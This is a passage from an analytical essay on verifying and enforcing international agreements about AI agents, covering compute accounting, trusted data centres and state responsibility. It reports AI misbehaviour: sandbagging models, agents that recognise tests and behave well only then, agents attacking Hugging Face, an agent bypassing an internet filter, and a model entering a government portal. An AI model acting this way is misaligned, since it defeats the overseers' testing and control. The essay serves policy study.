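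A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had less encouraging results. One team trained some models to do worse than they could on certain tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, and a second team couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. A little extra training on correct answers brought back the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game was about hidden abilities, not hidden aims, but inspectors need to look for both, because a model that seems too weak to negotiate a debt purchase may not get much scrutiny.

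### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell a test from real work can behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Suppose X's agent would go after the supplier in 5% of real cases. If it never recognises a test, 100 tests have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it fails 0.5% of tests overall, and 100 tests have a 39% chance of catching it.

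Inspectors could make up for this with about 920 tests, but only if they knew how often the agent recognised a test. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Inspectors therefore can't tell from a long record of passes alone whether an agent is safe or just behaves well when it recognises a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already acting on beliefs about how their test was scored.

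A state can also recognise when its AI agent is being tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a dishonest operator of a public AI service might identify inspectors by their prompts or network addresses and fake the results, though it says this may be difficult. An inspector who tests an agent from outside therefore has to consider evasion by both the agent and its state.

One defence is to make tests look like real work, for example by replaying tasks that X's agents have done before, but then Y may learn what those tasks were. Another, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is for states to develop their own tests and keep at least part of them hidden, so that developers can't train models to pass them. But X would want to read Y's tests in case they were designed to extract its secrets. *Verifying International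 Agreements on AI* suggests limiting the tests' output instead. If a test can produce only "pass" or "fail", X can let it run without seeing the questions.

Y also has to know that the model it tests is the one X uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running both the tests and the real work in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip could then confirm that the same model ran each time. AISI has used this kind of technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

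Current chips may not keep out a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component made by Intel, despite its high security certification.

### Finding out what X runs

Now suppose that X's agents pass every test and that the tests are sound. Y still doesn't know what X will tell them to do, or whether X has other agents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the job of checking a state's large-scale AI work into four questions:

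- Did X really do the computing it reported?
- Do the models, data and code in those reports meet the rules?
- Is X doing unreported work in data centres that Y knows about?
- Does X have AI data centres that Y doesn't know about?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If Y has a 90% chance of catching a false report, an 80% chance of catching unreported work in a known data centre, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, X will use a hidden one and face a 20% risk of being caught. Improving the first two checks wouldn't raise that risk.

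Harack and colleagues add that it is much easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. X can show inspectors a well-behaved agent in an afternoon, but it can't show them that it has no badly behaved ones. Inspectors can get closer to proof by tracking a resource that X has in limited supply. The best candidate is computing power, because AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

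### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting works like an audit of a company's cash. Inspectors establish how many chips X has, calculate how much computing those chips could do, and subtract the work that X has reported and the inspectors have checked. If almost nothing is left over, X can't have used those chips for much else.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 97% of these, the remaining 216,000 are equivalent to 300 chips running all month. That is far too few to train a leading model, but it could be plenty for agents that study a company, find its creditors and negotiate to buy its debt.

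*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on work that uses thousands of chips for months, and acknowledges that smaller deployments could go undetected because their power use falls within the sensors' margin of error. Harack and colleagues likewise focus more on how states create models than on how they use them, because they expect agreements about the early stages to be easier to keep stable. These methods are therefore weakest for behavioural commitments, which concern how models are used.

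Hidden data centres are a bigger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, and some of the remaining 4.5 million have no known owner. X's debt-buying agents might need only a few racks in an ordinary office building.

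*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. It lists physical inspection and power monitoring among those that governments could use now. Meters built into chips would make the accounting far more exact, but the paper lists them among those still in research and development.

### Checking reported work

Inspectors can check that X did the work it reported by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it on chips they trust. If X says it trained a model on certain data, repeating part of that training should give about the same result. Inspectors can also compare the reports with physical measurements such as power draw, which follows a different pattern when training a model than when running a finished one.

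Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current a chip draws can reveal hidden training. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran it or sat idle. He trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so he didn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. He then hid 188 bursts of training in periods when the chip was supposed to be running the model. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

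The method depends on clean recordings of the permitted work, which inspectors have to make on X's own chips. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one of his disguised training runs completely, without raising more alarms on permitted work. It still caught undisguised training, so testing it on that didn't expose the problem. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector, as a government probably would.

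Even a perfect version wouldn't help Y with the debt purchase. It can reveal training disguised as ordinary use, but an agent buying the supplier's debt is ordinary use. X could report "investment agents, 40 chips", and every measurement would match the report.

Inspectors could learn more from a record of the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts everything entering and leaving a data centre and stores a time-stamped fingerprint of it, a short code that altered data would not match. If Y later questions some of the work, X has to produce data that matches the fingerprints. An agent's instructions usually reach it over a network, so X couldn't later replace a hostile order with an innocent one. The design is only a schematic, however, and leaves open how to decide whether the recorded work complied with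 the rules.

### A data centre both sides trust

Someone still has to read the data, and X won't let Y's officials do it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. X's own data centres would produce fingerprints of their work as they ran. X would then send the work itself, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which would confirm that it matched the fingerprints, run Y's secret tests on it, and release only the results.

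*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how X and Y could share control of such a place. Y would supply and operate the chips, so that X couldn't tamper with the results. X would control the building, block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave. Neither side would have to trust the other's staff, although either side could still bribe them.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop and install, while new chip features would take years to spread. But their list of remaining research includes a realistic plan for the neutral data centre, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared trusted computing infrastructure "a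 tall order". Harack and colleagues expect that verification of AI in weapons, which matters for the promises made in Lima and Shenzhen, will still be limited even after five years.

### Which checks could reveal a hostile purpose

The trusted data centre is the only hardware method that could show why X's agents were buying the debt, and only if it examined their instructions. Harack and colleagues note that outsiders learn little from a data centre's size and chips, because people can use the same hardware with "many different kinds of intent".

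Suppose the parties agreed to check only whether each of X's instructions to its agents involved seeking influence over a company that supplies Y's grid. The centre would answer yes or no, and X's other plans would stay secret. This test would catch a minister who typed the order in plain words, but it would miss a spoken order that reached the agent as a request for "undervalued debt in the electrical equipment sector". It would also miss agents that X ran on unreported chips.

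X might not agree to the test in the first place, because Y would be asking to inspect conduct that the treaty permits.

People may be a better source, because they can reveal a purpose that no one has written down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that whistleblower programmes and interviews need comparatively little preparation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of people exposing breaches that verification had not. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. Iran was subject to inspections, but an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed a breach.

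Those programmes needed many scientists and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that methods based on staff are unlikely to be reliable when an AI deployment is small, because so few people need to know about it.

### Two features that make a technology hard to inspect

Political scientists have found similar difficulties with older technologies. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into civilian life.

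Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses two examples. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so a satellite can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when two uses of a technology look alike, and if the technology is part of ordinary industry, closer inspection exposes more of that industry.

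Daley places the computing behind advanced AI between the two. A large training cluster is conspicuous, like a silo, but its chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day.

X's investment agents are closer to the fermenter. A request to buy the supplier's debt looks much like banks' everyday requests to their own agents, so inspectors would have to read through a large part of X's financial business to find it. Testing an agent's dispositions avoids some of this, because inspectors can take a copy of the agent away from X's banks and ministries and test it on invented tasks. They can't do the same with X's orders, because they wouldn't learn from an invented order what X had really asked for.

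### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often fail to reach agreements because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack that rival later. If it needs more access than the rival can safely give, the two have no deal, even if both would prefer one.

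The earlier example shows how this could happen. Intrusion was worth 10 to X, public data was worth 4, and the penalty for exposure was 20. X keeps its promise only if its chance of exposure is above 30%, because at 30% intrusion is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, the same as public data. With agents that never talked, the chance was 20%, so inspections would have to add more than 10 percentage points. If the most intrusive inspections X will accept add only 5, Y can't rely on the promise. Inspections that let Y read the agents' orders might add 40 points, but they would also reveal X's plans everywhere else.

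Daley recounts that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections could show whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also be used to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Similarly, Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verification for biological weapons, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

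Better technology won't necessarily make the trade-off easier. Daley points out that software good enough to spot a banned training run in a set of power readings could also work out how fast a laboratory runs its experiments, or where a country's computing is fragile. X would have to consider what Y might learn from stored readings with better software ten years later. X might then share less, which would leave Y less certain and lead Y to ask for more.

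Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Inspections should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. He considers this approach unproven for advanced AI against a hostile government.

Verification looks more achievable for AI-originated evasion than for state-directed evasion. In the first case, Y wants to know whether X's agents would target Y's suppliers without being ordered to, and X can let Y find out without revealing any of its plans. In the second, Y wants to know what X has ordered, which is what X most wants to hide. A yes-or-no test in a trusted data centre could limit what Y learns, but a truthful "yes" would still reveal a secret operation. X might refuse the test whether or not it was guilty, as it might with a request for its logs.

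The table applies each check to X and Y.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Agents that go after Y's supplier without an order | Agents that recognise the test; orders that X gives later | Situations in which Y could lead X's agents astray |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Aims that X never meant its agents to have | Hostile orders to an obedient agent | X's model weights and training data, unless the audit takes place in a sealed facility |
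| Accounting for computing power | Large unreported training runs and deployments | A few hundred chips' worth of work; small hidden sites; the purpose of any work | The size and location of X's computing resources |
| Checks on reported work | False reports; training disguised as ordinary use | A hostile order carried out as ordinary use | When and how heavily X uses its chips; its models and data too, if Y reruns the work without a sealed facility |
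| Tests of agents' instructions in a trusted data centre | A hostile order in writing | Spoken or disguised orders; agents on unreported chips | Whether X gave such an order; all of X's instructions if the centre leaks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The purpose of an act, including spoken orders | Operations that very few people know about | Anything else the staff know |

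## Whether states should answer for what their AI did uninstructed

Inspections deter X only if X expects to be penalized for what they uncover. A minister can weigh that penalty before ordering an agent into Y's grid. A misaligned agent has no reason to, because sanctions against X don't affect anything it wants. A penalty can influence such an agent only by giving X a reason to train it better, watch it more closely or keep it switched off. A loyal-but-lawless agent takes X's losses into account, so it may hold back for the same reason a minister would.

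If Y punishes X for every breach, it will sometimes punish a government whose only fault was trusting its software. But if Y excuses breaches that nobody ordered, X can order a breach and claim that nobody did.

### What the excuse is worth

Suppose X would gain 10 more by breaking its promise not to intrude on Y's grid than by doing anything the treaty still permits. Y detects half of all breaches and imposes a penalty of 30 for each one it detects. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain, so X doesn't order a breach.

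Now suppose that X can plead "the AI did it", and that Y accepts this half the time. The expected penalty falls to 7.5, and X orders the breach. Y could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 40, but an honest state that failed to prove its innocence would then face the higher penalty too.

The excuse also affects how much X does to prevent breaches by its agents. Say there is a 10% chance each year that an agent breaches the promise without an order, and that a safeguard costing 1 a year would cut this to 2%. Under strict responsibility, X answers for a breach no matter who chose it, so the safeguard saves X 8% of 15, or 1.2 a year, and X buys it. If Y excuses all uninstructed breaches, the safeguard saves X nothing, so X doesn't buy it.

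Under fault-based responsibility, X answers for an uninstructed breach only if it was careless, which here means that it didn't have the safeguard.

| Y's rule for uninstructed breaches | X's yearly cost without the safeguard | X's yearly cost with it | Does X buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always answers (strict) | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| X answers only if it lacked the safeguard (fault-based) | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
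| The excuse works half the time | 0.75 | 1.15 | No |
| Y excuses them all | 0 | 1 | No |

Fault-based responsibility seems fairer, and in this example it gives X just as much reason to buy the safeguard. But Y has to be able to check that the safeguard was running. X could also install it, order a breach anyway and pass the breach off as part of the remaining 2%. Strict responsibility avoids this because Y doesn't have to find out whether X ordered the breach.

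The strict rule also gives X more reason not to use an agent at all. An agent that earns X 1.2 a year is worth running under the fault-based rule, where it costs 1, but not under the strict rule, where it costs 1.3. Y would probably welcome that, but X would see it as losing a useful agent over a risk X had done its best to reduce.

The example so far has assumed that X gains nothing from uninstructed breaches. If a loyal-but-lawless agent breaks into the grid and X keeps the benefit of 10, X loses only 5 on average from the breach. The safeguard then saves X just 0.4 a year, so X doesn't buy it even under strict responsibility. For X to buy it, Y would have to raise the penalty above 45 or make X give up what the agent gained.

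### The price of owning up

A serious drawback of strict responsibility is that it discourages honesty. If X discovers that one of its agents has broken into Y's grid, it loses 30 for certain by reporting the breach but only 15 on average by keeping quiet, because Y may never notice. X will therefore conceal the breach unless Y sets the penalty for disclosed breaches below 15.

Y can't reduce the charge too far, though. If the charge for a confessed breach were only 8, X could order one, confess and keep the gain of 10. At 12, X would no longer gain by ordering a breach, but the safeguard would save it only 0.96 a year, slightly less than the safeguard's price. Only a charge between 12.5 and 15 would lead X to report breaches, refrain from ordering them and pay for the safeguard. Real governments couldn't set a penalty that precisely, especially when much of it consists of lost trust.

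A discount for disclosure also gives X little reason to look for breaches. At a charge of 14, finding and reporting a breach saves X only 1 compared with never knowing about it. With a 10% chance of a breach each year, monitoring is worth at most 0.1 a year to X, so Y would probably need to make monitoring a separate duty.

### Penalising what the treaty permits

These penalties all depend on a breach. The main statement of when a state must answer for an act is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission explains in its commentary that responsibility results "exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". The articles don't add to what a treaty forbids, so they don't fill any gap in X's promise.

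Buying the supplier's debt breaks no promise, so X owes Y nothing for it, whether a minister or an agent made the decision. This also limits how Y can respond. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to another state's wrongful act, from retorsion, which is unfriendly but always lawful. Y could suspend its trade obligations to X after a break-in, but after the debt purchase it could only take steps such as withdrawing its ambassador or barring X's investors. In the original example, the supplier route was worth 5 more to X than public data, so those steps would have to reduce X's payoff by more than 5 to deter the purchase.

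A similar problem has come up in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty until 1995, banned import quotas. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) describe how the Nixon administration got round the ban to protect American steelmakers from Japanese imports. Its lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese companies "volunteered" to limit their own sales. The United States imposed no quota, though the companies might well have expected one if they had refused.

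Article 23 of the GATT let a state complain about any measure that deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement, "whether or not it conflicts with the provisions" (quoted in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*). A clause like this would let Y complain about the debt purchase without proving a breach or finding out who had decided on it. But X couldn't be sure in advance which investments would bring a complaint, and someone would have to decide what Y was entitled to expect. The GATT's procedure was weak. Either party could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once before the World Trade Organization replaced it with a stronger system.

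Doubtful conduct may lead to worse if nobody responds to it. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required the United States and the Soviet Union to put new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the American silence contributed to the decision to build there. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

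### When an act counts as the state's own

States and courts widely accept the articles on state responsibility as an authoritative statement of customary law, the rules that bind states without a treaty. The articles are not themselves a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002).

A state can act only through others, so the articles set out whose conduct counts as its own. Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and Article 5 covers other bodies the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority. Article 7 makes the state responsible for what any of these do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an officer in X's cyber command broke into Y's grid while on duty but against orders, X would have to answer for it.

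So "our officer did it without permission" is no defence. In principle, neither the officer's state of mind nor the government's intentions affect whether the act is attributable to X. This is close to strict responsibility, although whether X is in breach also depends on what it promised. If X promised that its agents would not intrude, any intrusion attributable to X is a breach. If it promised only to take reasonable steps to prevent intrusion, Y would have to show that X had been careless.

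The law is less clear when an AI agent disobeys, because the articles on state responsibility were written with people in mind. An agent that is neither a legal person nor part of a state organ may fall outside them, leaving what *Treaty-Following AI* calls a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is legally responsible for the breach even though a state deployed the agent.

X might also plead force majeure. Article 23 of the 2001 UN General Assembly text excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to keep an obligation. A state can't use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

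X would struggle to meet these conditions. It chose to deploy the agent, and since July 2026 no government could easily claim that it hadn't foreseen agents breaking into other people's systems. X might have a better case if a third state had hijacked the agent, unless X's own poor security had made that possible. Y could also ask for a treaty clause in which X accepts the risk of uninstructed breaches, which should rule out the plea.

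### Private developers

If a private company deploys the agent, X usually doesn't have to answer for its acts. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's only when that person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 adds conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. X's president might do this by boasting about a company's break-in and refusing to give up the access.

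States also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take care that activities under their jurisdiction don't violate other states' rights. Some lawyers doubt that the duty covers harm done through computers, because the International Law Commission's work on cross-border harm refers to physical consequences. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal scholar Talita Dias, who finds that most states that have taken a position think the duty applies online too.

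Due diligence is a form of fault-based responsibility. If X knew that a company's agents tended to break into foreign networks and did nothing, Y could make a good case against X. But if X had sensible rules and inspectors, and an agent escaped anyway, Y might have no claim against X. Y also couldn't bring an international claim against the company, because private businesses generally aren't liable under international law for the harm they cause.

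The difference matters because private companies build most of the leading systems. When an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare portal, nobody suggested that the US government had ordered it. Australia would therefore have needed to show a lack of due diligence by the US government to hold the United States responsible. Britain would find it harder to deny responsibility if the agents at its AI Security Institute had breached a treaty, because a government body was running them, even though private companies had built the models.

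A strict rule for government agents and a looser one for private agents would also give X a reason to leave risky work to companies. Y would then have to prove that X had instructed the company or controlled what it did.

### Treating an agent's acts as the state's

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to close the gap for agents that states deploy by treating the agents' actions as the deploying state's own. It would do this through an "evolutive" reading of the existing articles, in which their meaning can change with circumstances. The agents would be tools with no legal standing of their own.

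It prefers this to three alternatives. States could negotiate a new strict liability regime, like the one for damage by space objects, but this would be slow. They could recognise AI agents as persons under international law, but that would separate the agents from their states and give X someone else to blame. Or they could give agents legal personality under domestic law and designate them as state organs. That would bring the agents under Articles 4 and 7, but it is a bigger change than the proposal needs.

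An AI agent might exploit its unclear legal status. It could reason that a treaty binds only states, that it is neither a state nor acting as one, and that the treaty therefore doesn't apply to it. Attributing the agent's acts to its state would remove that argument.

One objection is that the articles are about people. In reply, *Treaty-Following AI* cites Haataja, who points out that the articles refer to "entities" as well as persons. It also cites Pacholska, who argues that fully autonomous weapons could count as agents of the state that uses them. Early arbitrators and the International Court of Justice used the word "agent" broadly, although they too were thinking of people.

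Jaemin Lee raises a deeper objection, about AI in general rather than this proposal. As Verfassungsblog (2024) summarises his view, AI systems may eventually exceed human control so far that it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions it neither knew about nor controlled. Verfassungsblog disagrees, arguing that existing law can attribute violations by current and future systems to states, directly or indirectly. Just Security similarly warns against overlooking the international law that already applies to AI agents.

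Lee's objection is stronger as a point about fairness than as a reason to think that excusing X would make Y safer. X may not control what its agent does on a particular day, but it decides whether to deploy the agent, what access to give it and when to stop it. If X can't control its agents, Y has even more reason to want X to bear the consequences of using them.

*Treaty-Following AI* itself also warns that attributing an agent's uninstructed breach to X could destabilise the treaty and expose X to countermeasures, and that the dispute might escalate into a military one. A penalty agreed in advance by both sides would probably be safer than leaving Y to decide how strongly to respond. Legal attribution also doesn't help Y discover whose agent it was. If Y's grid is attacked, Y may be unable to prove that an AI agent was involved, let alone one of X's.

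The law remains unsettled. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes state responsibility as a relatively underexplored perspective. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) still treats how to assess responsibility for harm by partly autonomous cyber systems as an open question. X and Y would be unwise to sign a treaty that left the question to a future court.

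### Whether states need help or punishment

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about why states fail to keep treaties. Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break them on purpose. They accept that nobody can prove this statistically, but adopt it as a working assumption because it draws attention to ways of improving compliance other than sanctions. They think the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large social or economic changes take.

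For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't gather the data without technical help. The parties set up a group of experts to work out what was needed, and the treaty became the first to provide significant money to help poorer countries comply.

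Chayes and Chayes contrast two kinds of treaty. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states carry out such tests, and any state can refrain from them. To comply with a treaty on sulphur dioxide, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, and it may fail despite trying. Although X deploys its own agents, much as a state conducts its own nuclear tests, its promise about them may in practice be closer to the sulphur treaty, because the agents don't always follow X's orders.

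Downs and colleagues reply that a good record of compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, but overlooks the possibility that those orchestras have switched to easier music. States may likewise sign "shallow" treaties, which require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. SALT II, for instance, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%.

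Deeper treaties require more punishment, because cheating on them is more tempting. In a model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs, Downs and colleagues calculate how long renewed high tariffs must last to make cheating unprofitable. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, two rounds are enough. Even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it stood to gain, regardless of how much the victim has suffered.

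Some cheating is deliberate. Downs and colleagues cite evidence that Japan broke the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s systematically and often secretly. One of its cruisers was 20% bigger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a lack of capacity. But they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

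Breaches that an AI chose are a better fit for the approach of Chayes and Chayes. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs calls the causes this school emphasises "nonvolitional", and a sincere government whose agent disobeys did not choose the breach. Punishment achieves little if there is no good safeguard to buy. If the best one available cut the yearly risk only from 10% to 8%, it would save X 0.3, so X wouldn't pay 1 for it. Help could make a bigger difference. If Y shared its methods and halved the price of the original safeguard to 0.5, the safeguard would still save X 0.6 even if Y excused half of the uninstructed breaches, so X would buy it.

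However, a state's inability to comply can be a choice. Downs and colleagues note that the states that broke international fisheries rules were often rich and could have monitored their fishermen if they had thought it worthwhile. The states with the most capable AI agents are also rich, and nobody forces them to deploy agents they can't control.

The history of oil pollution suggests that penalties can work even when the state or company didn't intend a breach. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. After 1978 they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Y could similarly fine X for not having a safeguard, instead of waiting for a breach. If inspectors could always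 tell whether X had the safeguard in the example, a yearly fine of just over 1 would be enough to make X buy it. However, software is harder to inspect than a ballast tank.

When a government orders a breach, the right response is the enforcement that Downs and colleagues recommend. Technical assistance or a clearer explanation of the treaty wouldn't deter a minister who wants access to Y's grid.

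Their argument also helps explain evasion. While the supplier route was open, X's promise not to intrude was shallow, and Y might have concluded from several years without a breach that the treaty was working.

Governments may not want penalties large enough to support a deep treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when pressure at home is strong. An excuse for uninstructed breaches could give leaders the same leeway in an AI treaty. X and Y would each like the other to answer strictly for its agents, but each might accept the excuse for the other in order to have it for itself.

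## Which remedies work against which threat

Penalties are only one way for Y to make X keep its promise. Y can also press X to fix its agents, ask for a wider promise, or offer X something that X would not want to lose. Y can insist on agents that refuse to break the treaty, or try to stop X from building the most capable agents.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change what an actor gains from each option (U in the earlier notation), from "hard" ones, which remove options (shrinking A). A soft device works only on an actor whose objective it affects, so one that works on X's government may not work on X's agents, whose objectives may be different.

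### Repairing or withdrawing the agents

If X's agents bought the supplier's debt on their own, X can retrain them, narrow their permissions or switch them off. Narrowing their permissions is probably quickest. X could require a human signature for any purchase in Y's energy sector and have its payment software block unsigned purchases. An instruction alone might not be enough, since written limits didn't stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

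A pause stops the agents while it lasts but doesn't change what they will do afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause.

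None of this helps if a minister ordered the purchase, because the agents were working properly. X could retrain them and then give the same order again.

Withdrawal could stop an order only if Y controlled the switch. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt each other's AI development by withholding them. Finke hopes for such a system but plans for a world without it. States would find it even harder to accept keys to agents already at work. If Y could switch off the agents that ran X's ports or tax offices, Y would have the kind of hold over X that it doesn't want X to have over Y's grid.

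### Widening the rule

If X exploited a gap in its promise, Y can ask to close it. The naval powers tried this between the world wars.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could each have. It limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons but did not cap the number of cruisers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The negotiators knew about this gap. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history published by GlobalSecurity, records that the United States had proposed a cap on the total tonnage of cruisers and other small warships, but Britain and France objected.

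The navies then competed in cruisers, and none wanted to build one smaller than the 10,000-ton maximum. The United States alone built 27 cruisers under the 1922 treaty and its successor.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept the limits. Japan was allowed 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones, which had smaller guns, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to stop building large light cruisers for six years, the Peace Economy Project reports. This suggests that the competition had moved again, this time to large light cruisers. By then Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, had refused to extend the treaties.

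Widening a rule can work against a state, but only slowly and only while the state is willing to sign. In the earlier example, extending the ban to suppliers reduced the value of X's best permitted option from 9 to 4, but X had to agree to the extension.

A wider rule does little against evasion by the AI itself. Changing the rule's text doesn't change how X's agents behave, so X still has to build the new wording into their training or permissions. Even that can't cover everything. *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that nobody can write a complete contract between a person and an AI, because training never covers every combination of situation and action the AI will meet. Agents can also find gaps quickly. Those in the Hugging Face incident found a new way to communicate the day after testing resumed, whereas a navy needed years to design and build a cruiser that exploited a gap in the rules.

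### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. Because the ban doesn't depend on a complete list of substances, it immediately covers any new poison invented as a weapon.

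X and Y could similarly promise not to use AI agents to gain the means to disrupt each other's infrastructure. Such a promise would cover intrusion, the supplier's debt and channels nobody has thought of yet.

Verification would be harder, however. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. That takes expertise, and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

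Y could copy the chemical treaty's test of type and quantity. If X's agents paid 130 million for debt with a market value of 100 million, profit would be a poor explanation for the purchase. But X could avoid suspicion by waiting for a lower price.

A ban by purpose also makes it harder to tell whether a breach has happened. Y can prove a breach of a ban on intrusion just by showing that X's agents broke in, but a ban by purpose is breached only if somebody had the forbidden purpose. If the minister wanted good investments and the agent wanted leverage, X could argue that it never had that purpose.

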